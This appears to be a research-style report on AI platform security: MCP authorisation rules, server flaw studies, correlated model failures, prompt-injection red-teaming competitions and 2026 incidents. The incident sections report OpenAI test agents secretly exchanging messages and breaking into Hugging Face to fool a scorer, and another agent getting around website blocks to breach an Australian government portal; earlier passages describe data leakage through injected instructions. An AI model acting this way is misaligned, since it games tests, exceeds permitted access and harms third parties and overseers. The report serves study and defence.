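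| December 2025 | Anthropic transfers MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation | |
| July 2026 | Downloads of MCP software pass 400 million a month | Clients must check who issued a sign-in response |

The March 2025 rules came out eight weeks before OpenAI adopted the protocol. They use OAuth (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025), the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The lawyer signs in with the calendar company and approves certain kinds of access. The client then receives a token for that access, but not the lawyer's password.

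The other rules came after OpenAI had adopted the protocol. The June revision deals with a malicious server that tries to obtain a token it shouldn't have. Suppose the law firm connects both its document store and a malicious travel-booking server. If one token worked for both, the travel server could use the token it received to open client files. Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore requires a client to name the server it wants a token for. This protects the files only if the document store also rejects tokens meant for another server.

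In November 2025 the protocol added incremental consent, which lets an assistant start with limited access and request more when a task needs it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The lawyer might let the assistant read the calendar first and decide later whether it can change appointments. By that November, *One Year of MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already described the protocol as a de facto standard.

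The July 2026 revision addresses a mix-up between sign-in services. A client with several connectors uses several of these services, and a malicious one can try to make the client send it a code issued by a legitimate one. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to check that the service named in the response matches the one it recorded at the start. The client must also store separate credentials for each service and never use them with another. The protection is incomplete because the protocol only recommends that sign-in services include their name, and the client has nothing to compare if they leave it out.

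None of these later defences required a new discovery. Internet engineers published the methods for naming a token's destination in 2020 and for naming the sign-in service in 2022, and MCP adopted each more than four years later. This fits Anderson's account of platforms that open up first and add security afterwards, though MCP added it much sooner after release than Microsoft, which took about a decade. Four revisions added authorisation rules within twenty months of the protocol's release.

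Whether the rules came before mass adoption depends partly on what counts as mass adoption. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits (ready-made code for building clients and servers) quadrupled during 2026, which implies about 100 million a month at the start of the year. By that measure, most of the growth came after the first three sets of rules. But automated systems may download the same kit many times, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users.

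### The protocol is slowing down

The first four versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared within about thirteen months, and the intervals have since grown. The second version came about five months after the date of the first, the third less than three months later, and the fourth after another five. The July 2026 version followed eight months later. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, which would make another eight-month interval. They plan a six-month cycle from then on.

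The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are also giving developers more time to adjust. Before the November 2025 release, software makers had 14 days to test a near-final version, according to the protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). Since July 2026, the maintainers have had to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. That is twice the notice OpenAI promises before retiring a model and six times the notice Anthropic promises.

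The layer that connects models to other software is becoming more predictable, while the models are not. This is some of the best evidence for the maturity view, but it has more to do with rival companies agreeing on one protocol, MCP, than with the number of companies training models. Twenty frontier developers could have adopted the same protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which also supports many other shared software projects.

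Slower releases can still contain large changes. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, Jaiswal (2026) calls the July version the biggest update since launch. The update removed sessions, in which the client and server kept track of an ongoing connection. Every request now carries the information needed to understand it. If a server has to remember earlier steps, it gives the client a label, called a handle, to include in later requests.

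This simplifies the connection, but the handle now needs protection. Handles are ordinary tool inputs, so the model can read them, and text in a hostile email might cause it to reveal one. An outsider could then get access to the lawyer's work if the server accepted the handle as proof of identity. The damage would be small if the server also checked the user's token each time.

The same revision also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to write text on its behalf. Sampling gives an outside company another way to feed text to the model. The maintainers have told developers to use a model provider's interface directly instead. Sampling will keep working during the notice period, so a platform that already supports it stays exposed until it turns the feature off.

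### Faults in deployed servers

Rules for connectors improve security only if server developers follow them. Three studies from 2026 looked for faults in real servers and software.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists nine sign-in flaws in four categories. Its researchers built a partly automated system to look for these flaws, tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and found at least one flaw in every server. The tests used as few steps as possible to confirm a flaw and did not touch real users' data. The work led to nine entries in the CVE catalogue, the main public list of known software flaws.

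Those 119 servers weren't a random sample, because the study covered only servers with OAuth that the researchers were able to test. If the sample had been random, the share of flawed servers in the whole group would almost certainly be above 97 percent. An attacker also might not have been able to take over all 119, since a missing check may be exploitable only when the user clicks a hostile link at the right moment. Still, the operators of these servers had at least tried to follow the protocol's approach to signing in. The study appeared in May, so it can't show whether the July rules helped.

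*Exposed by Design* cites a scan by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 servers on the public internet, most of which didn't use OAuth. Some of these may not need it, because a server that only reports the weather, for example, has nothing private to protect. Others may use a different kind of key. The scan therefore doesn't show what share of the servers an intruder could misuse.

*Exposed by Design* went further by sending servers test requests and observing how they behaved. It confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and audited 414 of them for ten categories of weakness. GitHub's public database of security advisories registered 68 of the vulnerabilities the study found. Dividing 68 by 414 does not give the share of servers with a weakness, because one server can have several, a flaw in shared code can affect many servers, and some weaknesses never get an entry in the database.

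Both sets of tests miss servers on private networks and on users' own computers. They also count a hobby project and a connector with a million users as one server each. If most people use a few well-maintained connectors, the average user's risk could be much lower than the average server's. It could also be higher, since popular connectors attract more attackers. To estimate users' risk, a regulator would need to know how much each server is used, and the platforms mostly keep those records private.

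Counts of published flaws have a simpler problem. "MCP" abbreviates several other things, so searching a database for it returns many irrelevant results. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept only 24 after checking them. Anyone who had quoted the first number would have overstated the problem fivefold. (It is a coincidence that the study of sign-in security also tested 119 servers.)

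Most of the 24 flaws were of high or critical severity. The flaws affected servers, clients and the software kits. The most common kinds were command injection and path traversal, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. In command injection, a close relative of SQL injection, an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's commands. In path traversal, an attacker asks for a file outside the folder that the program is supposed to use.

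These faults have reliable fixes, which is mildly encouraging because prompt injection may not have one. But better models won't remove these faults. If a document connector fails to check file names, an attacker who can reach it directly may not need to fool a model.

### Which faults the provider can repair

The law firm's assistant depends on parts that different organisations control. A central repair like the one for EchoLeak applies only to the parts that the provider runs.

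| Fault in the assistant | Who can repair it | Who benefits from one repair |
|---|---|---|
| The hosted model follows hidden instructions too easily | The developer | Every customer of that model |
| The platform's web tool can leak data | The platform | Every customer who uses the tool |
| The platform's own calendar connector has a bug | The platform | Every customer who uses the connector |
| Another company's hosted connector has a bug | That company | Its customers on every platform |
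| The firm runs an outdated connector on its own server | The firm | The firm |
| The assistant can open every client's files | The firm | The firm |
| A former employee's credentials still work | The firm | The firm |

Anthropic made a repair of the second kind on 7 October 2026, according to its release notes. It concerned managed agents, which Anthropic runs for customers. An attacker can hide instructions in an email for an agent to open the attacker's web address with stolen information added to the end. When the agent requests the page, the attacker's server records the information, even if the agent has no permission to send email.

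Anthropic changed the web tool to open only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in search results or on a page the tool fetched earlier. It doesn't open addresses that the model made up or that appear only in an attached document or an MCP connector. Customers got this protection without installing anything. Some may also have lost a function they relied on, such as opening links in an attached report, and may now have to copy each address into a message.

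The rule can't stop every leak. A page the agent is allowed to open may contain many links, and an attacker might learn a little from which one the agent chooses. An assistant with permission to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

Another change on the same day involved a setting that customers could easily misunderstand. Anthropic lets customers limit a managed agent's network access to a list of approved sites, but before 7 October the list did not apply to the agent's web search and web fetch tools. A law firm that had approved only its document store could reasonably have believed that its agent was unable to open any other site. The list now applies to these tools too, except for agents that run on a customer's own systems.

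Platforms also offer safeguards that each customer has to turn on. In August 2026 Anthropic gave large customers the option of scanning third-party plugins for malicious content when someone uploads or edits them. These scans can't catch a remote server that changes its behaviour later. Since September 2026 OpenAI has let administrators set a maximum lifetime for access keys, and since October it has let some customers have a second model review an agent's requests to use tools. In May it introduced a tunnel that connects its products to MCP servers on a private network without exposing them to the internet. The tunnel would hide the law firm's document server from many attackers and from the kind of internet scan that Zhou and colleagues carried out, but it would not reduce the server's permissions or fix its bugs.

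Adding connectors can cancel the benefit of a repair the developer makes to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each connector from an outside company has a 5 percent chance of developing a serious flaw each year. A firm's yearly chance of at least one such flaw is about 10 percent with two connectors and 34 percent with eight. Those chances would stay the same even if the developer doubled the model's resistance to hostile text.

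### Is one shared protocol easier to secure?

Supporters of the maturity view can reply that MCP replaced a worse arrangement. Five platforms that each wanted to connect to 200 office services would need up to 1,000 private connections without a shared protocol, but only five clients and 200 servers with one. Security researchers can study a single set of rules, and a correction to those rules applies to all 205 programs.

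The protocol also makes testing easier. The maintainers publish tests that check whether a software kit follows the specification. Model Context Protocol reports that the official kit for the Ruby programming language passes all of them, including those for the July 2026 version. Programmers who use such a kit get much of the protocol right without studying the specification. A private connection between two companies would rarely get as much scrutiny.

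The studies of deployed servers don't refute this argument, because none compared MCP servers with private connectors to the same services. Private connectors might have just as many flaws and fewer people looking for them. A fair test would run the same checks on both kinds of connection to the same services.

But *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* traces the main types of flaw to ways of deploying servers that are specific to MCP. Findings like this weaken the common defence that the protocol's rules are sound and individual programmers are careless. When many programmers misapply a convention in the same way, it may need simpler rules or safer defaults. The July revision moved in that direction by deprecating the automatic method that clients had used to register with sign-in services and recommending a newer one.

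A shared protocol also makes connecting easier, which encourages people to make more connections. If MCP halved the number of flaws per connection but led customers to make four times as many connections, the total number of flaws would double. The growth in downloads suggests that this effect could be large, although nobody has measured the number of connections well enough to calculate it. A bug in a shared software kit can also appear in every server built with it.

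Corrections to the protocol also take time to reach users. A release note for the July version, copied on the tracker page *MCP*, warned that the previous version might stay in use for an undetermined time. The Agentic AI Foundation expected that most servers that only retrieve information would need modest changes. It advised a broader review for servers that depend on browser state, folders of files or long-running tasks. These are often the servers that can do the most damage, and they may be among the last to change.

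Large platforms could shorten the wait. Under the July rules, every server must list the versions of the protocol it supports, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could find out-of-date servers automatically and announce a date after which their assistants would stop connecting to them. Browser makers used the same kind of power over certificates. The platforms could easily enforce a deadline for the version number, but a server can support the newest version and still fail to check its tokens. They would have to test token checking separately, as the researchers did with the 119 servers.

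## Tests of whether different providers share the same weaknesses

The large platforms connect to other software through the same protocol, but they run different models. A law firm that fears an attack on one provider's model might keep a second provider in reserve. The second provider helps only if the attack fails on its model.

### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit a single vital system, such as the computers that direct air traffic, or it can spread by itself through a huge number of similar machines. A government can concentrate trained staff and money on protecting a few vital systems, but not on protecting millions of home and office computers, nearly all of which ran Microsoft Windows in 2003.

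A backup computer helps a hospital if the first one breaks down, but not if both have the flaw an attacker is using. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversity, just as farmers grow several crops so that one blight can't destroy the whole harvest. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in a government. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because customers would then depend on two monopolies.

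The trade association that published the seven authors' report had warned about software monopolies during the Microsoft antitrust case, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer's 2005 article *monoculture on the back of the envelope* acknowledges the main point of a good reply to the monoculture argument, that an organisation can manage risks consistently when all its systems are alike. Its staff have to learn only one system, and one repair works everywhere. One well-defended system may therefore be safer than ten weak ones. Microsoft's security overhaul showed how much a dominant supplier can change at once. A supplier can also add some diversity within a single product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft would scramble code in Windows Vista to make attacks by viruses and worms harder.

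Both halves of the 2003 argument apply to a hosted language model. The provider's servers are a vital system that specialists can guard closely. But the model processes emails from strangers for thousands of customers, and its weaknesses are the same for every customer.

### One supplier or ten

Suppose 100 organisations use AI assistants, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious flaw that would make all its customers fail. If one supplier serves all 100, they will all fail together in one year out of 20, on average, and none will fail in the other 19.

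Now let ten suppliers serve ten organisations each, with flaws that occur independently. At least one supplier has a flaw in about four years out of ten, but usually only its own ten customers fail. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, at five organisations a year:

- One supplier: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- Ten suppliers: 10 × 10 × 0.05 = 5

The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 5 percent with one supplier, but about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) with ten independent suppliers.

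The probability is that small only if the suppliers' flaws are independent. Suppose each supplier still has a 5 percent chance of a flaw, but there is a 4 percent chance that all ten share one. The chance that all ten fail together is then 4 percent, almost as high as the 5 percent chance of failure with a single supplier.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance that anyone fails | Chance that all 100 fail |
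|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten suppliers, no shared flaws | 5 | 40% | one in ten trillion |
| Ten suppliers, 1% chance of a shared flaw | 5 | 34% | 1% |
| Ten suppliers, 4% chance of a shared flaw | 5 | 14% | 4% |

Shared weaknesses also strengthen the case for a single well-defended system. A single supplier that cut its risk to 2 percent would do better than the ten suppliers in the last row, with two expected failures instead of five and half the chance of total failure. Compared with ten independent suppliers, it would still cause fewer failures on average, but it would bring back a 2 percent chance of total failure. That could be a bad trade for the hospitals in one city, because patients can go elsewhere only if another hospital is working.

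A limit on market share, like the 50 percent limit from 2003, reduces the damage only from flaws unique to one supplier, so the case for diversity depends on how much suppliers' flaws overlap.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. It compared pairs of models only on questions both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on many correct answers.

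On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

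Buying from another company doesn't necessarily avoid shared weaknesses. On Helm, which includes well-known commercial models, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face the two effects were closer, at about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. If the Helm pattern holds for current models, the leading products may be among the least useful backups for one another.

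Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, fewer than 1 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so models' shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

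Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. In a further test, the best model from each company graded other models' answers. The graders made some of the same mistakes as models less accurate than themselves, so they gave those models higher marks than they deserved. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. A platform that has a second model review an agent's actions may therefore get less protection than its operator expects.

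Models that differ in overall quality can still share a weakness. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested commercial models with 250 prompts in ten areas. Average scores ranged from 52 to 86 percent, but the mean score on privacy and impersonation was only 24 percent. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool, and the test used its own rules. Part of the shared weakness may arise because those rules are stricter than the ones developers train their models to follow.

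### Shared habits or hard questions

Two unrelated models may agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Nathanael Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for this when they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Most of the correlation on Helm disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, part of the correlation remained, and the models formed groups that seemed to follow developer and model family.

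This method can also hide similarity, because it measures a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated once the analysis included other companies' models. The researchers could not determine whether the Helm models were independent or too alike for the method to work.

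For the 100 organisations, this dispute matters less for the risk of simultaneous failure than for the choice of remedy. An attack that works on every model can make all ten suppliers fail together, whether the models learned the same bad habit or the attack is just hard to resist. Developers could correct a shared habit by training their models differently, but an attack that is hard for any model to resist may require protection outside the model, such as tighter permissions.

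Choosing models for their differences slightly reduces the errors they make when voting as a group. Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models from 20 providers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how differently the models wrote their answers to open-ended prompts, then used this measure to pick groups of five to vote on test questions. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose members were equally accurate. They think the benefit was modest partly because the models differed so little, even across 20 providers.

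Computer programs written by different models also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent. If fifty unrelated small companies use similar models to write their connectors, those connectors may therefore have similar flaws.

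### Attacks that carry over between providers

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, gives more direct evidence about security than wrong answers to exam questions do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public red-teaming competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several developers.

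Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants found successful attacks on every model for every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a document, succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks that a user typed directly.

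Attacks that beat the stronger models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15 to 50 percent of attacks carried over between models. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that tested only attacks hidden in outside material. To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, but attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

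Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
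| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

An attack doesn't always work twice, even on the same model. The attacks in the first row, which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, worked on other companies' models about as often as attacks on strong models worked when repeated on their original target. The first row covers only 44 attacks, so each percentage in the range could be off by about 15 points.

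In the example with ten suppliers, an attack that worked on only one supplier would affect ten organisations. If it also worked on 44 to 81 percent of the other suppliers, it would affect about 50 to 83 organisations on average. An attack that worked on the weakest supplier would probably work only on other weak ones. Diversity would therefore give more protection against attackers who can break only weak models than against those who can break the best one.

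These tests probably overstate how often an attack made for one model happens to work on another. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But real attackers can also reuse what has worked for them. Slight variations of one attack worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped with the analysis, drew much the same conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It suggested that the most widely successful attacks may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have reduced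 any bias towards particular companies.

### Attacks succeed less often on newer models

Some models have become much harder to attack. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 separate tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

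An earlier result from a different test looks far worse. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks beat that model 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the older one. Those high scores probably reflect real progress, though developers may also learn to handle a familiar test better than a new attack.

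Opus 4.5's failures also seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, about 99 percent of attackers would succeed within a hundred attempts, rather than 63 percent. Customers who use the model for one of the weak tasks are therefore likely to have the same problem, which an average success rate does not show.

Progress has been uneven across the market. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, some of them old, found that 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 8.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, 33.8 percent for the company's older GPT-4o-mini, and 41.9 percent for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4 percent, but it completed only 53 percent of its tasks under attack, down from 75 percent without one, so an attacker who can't take control of an assistant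 may still be able to stop it from working.

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, while Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts in a set of browser tests. We can't tell from these figures which model is safer, because one measures resistance to known attacks and the other measures the success of an attacker that keeps adapting. Google and Meta did not include a figure in their models' documentation. A common test would make the results comparable, and competitions are now frequent enough to provide one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

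Models can become harder to attack without becoming more independent. In the reruns, the attacks that succeeded against the strongest model were the most likely to work on other models. If better training mainly removes weaknesses found in only one model, the remaining weaknesses may be rarer but more widely shared. In the worked example, each supplier's risk might fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, with nearly all of that 1 percent coming from shared flaws. The 100 organisations would be much safer on average, but having ten suppliers would add very little protection.

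Developers could reduce shared weaknesses by exchanging information about attacks. After the competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the US and British government institutes received the full dataset. The institutes can therefore see better than any single developer which weaknesses several companies share. They could warn the other developers when an attack succeeds against the strongest model, which would also avoid some of the antitrust risk Ball sees in direct exchanges between competitors. This arrangement is easier to run when there are fewer developers.

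### From the laboratory to the market

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate section on single points of failure or on models becoming more alike. Bengio and colleagues divide systemic risks into effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. They limited this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission doesn't mean they found shared failure unlikely. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

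Competitions also differ from real attacks in ways that affect the success rate. Participants could read the agent's conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who writes to a law firm usually has neither advantage. But the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied allowed the agent only one turn, whereas a criminal can keep writing for weeks. The firm's exposure also depends on its assistant's permissions, since a weak model without access to client files may be less dangerous than a strong model that can open all of them.

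Like the scans of connectors, a competition counts each model once, however many people use it. Gray Swan is now running a three-week contest against agents as companies sell them, including their surrounding software. This should give a more realistic picture of the products, but not of how many customers have risky settings.

Rerunning an attack on an unchanging version of a model can't show how long the weakness would last in a hosted product. Suppose all ten suppliers have the same flaw and take an average of 30 days to fix it. The 100 organisations are then exposed for a total of 3,000 organisation-days. If they all used a single supplier that fixed the same flaw in four days, the total would be only 400. The order of repairs also matters, because one company's repair can reveal the flaw to attackers targeting the others, as Arora and colleagues found with older software.

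None of these experiments can show that market concentration made the models alike. Developers train on much of the same public text, read the same research and sometimes train one model on another's answers, so even forty companies could produce similar models. The 20 providers in Tieman and Markou's study already show that having many suppliers doesn't guarantee much variety. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, so a market of many companies adapting the same open-weight model could be less diverse than one with three independent developers.

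## What security incidents at large providers show

Tests of models leave out the staff, monitoring and other software that determine how much damage an attack does. Real incidents include all of these, and several in 2026 involved the largest developers. In some, the developer's own controls failed, while in others the failure began outside the developer, in business software, a code library or a network company.

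| Incident | Date | Where the failure began | Who noticed first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud outage | 20 October 2025 | Amazon's data centres in Virginia | Amazon and its customers | Same day |
| Cloudflare outage | 18 November 2025 | A network company that ChatGPT and Claude both used | Cloudflare and its customers | Same day |
| LiteLLM compromise | 24 March 2026 | A free code library | An engineer who had installed it | Same day |
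| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | A testing partner's machines | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June 2026 | An internal OpenAI agent | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September |
| Hugging Face break-in | From 10 July 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Entry into Anthropic's business systems | October 2026 | Other companies' business software | Anthropic, in part | 28 October |

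### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. It gave the test to tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

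Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents searched Hugging Face for data on how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. But they relied on a public description of the scorer, and OpenAI's version didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

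Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. This was the most important check, because much of the industry gets its open-weight models there, and a hidden change to a popular one could have reached far more organisations than the leaked data did. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

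Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. The company admitted its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI also hadn't switched on its software for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimated that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

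OpenAI could trace the attack within days because it had the agents' records. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer would have had records to search. OpenAI could also stop the agents at their source by ending the tests, withdrawing the research model and encrypting it, which nobody could do with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A market in which a few companies run the strongest models on their own servers therefore makes such attacks easier to trace and contain, provided those companies check their records.

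The repairs helped different groups. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its own systems, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. OpenAI monitored and isolated its research systems more strictly. It also reported flaws in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, to its maker. A fix could protect every other organisation that runs the program.

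It is less clear how much concentration added to the harm. Few organisations can afford to run so many capable agents at once, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent probably couldn't have. This links the damage to the size of the developer, but not to the number of developers, since ten companies as large as OpenAI could each run such a test.

The agents also worked under weaker safeguards than those in OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal instructions and control software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. A security standard that applied only to released products would not have covered the agents that did the damage.

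During the clean-up, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the providers blocked its requests. Their filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The providers had similar safeguards, and the effect on Hugging Face was much like an outage at all of them. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

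Much of this history comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the incident. Wijk and colleagues partly checked its account. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. But they looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they didn't investigate the missed warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own cluster or the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

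Even this limited check changed the account of the models' motive. In July, OpenAI had described models that would go to extreme lengths to find the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything after both reports came out.

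### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another internal OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When websites blocked its requests, the agent looked for other ways in and retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

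The direct harm seems to have been small. At a press conference on 24 September, Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics and there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent had also written files to the server, which investigators were still examining.

The delay in reporting the breach was a bigger problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

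| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
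| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days of delay and the government for 14. Part of OpenAI's delay was spent finding the breach, which nobody had noticed until the company reviewed what it called billions of training and test runs. The 29 days between documenting the breach and sending the email are harder to excuse. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and Albanese called both the delay and the method unacceptable.

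On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the risks of agents, prompted by an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The agency didn't know that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government server five weeks earlier, and OpenAI may not have known either.

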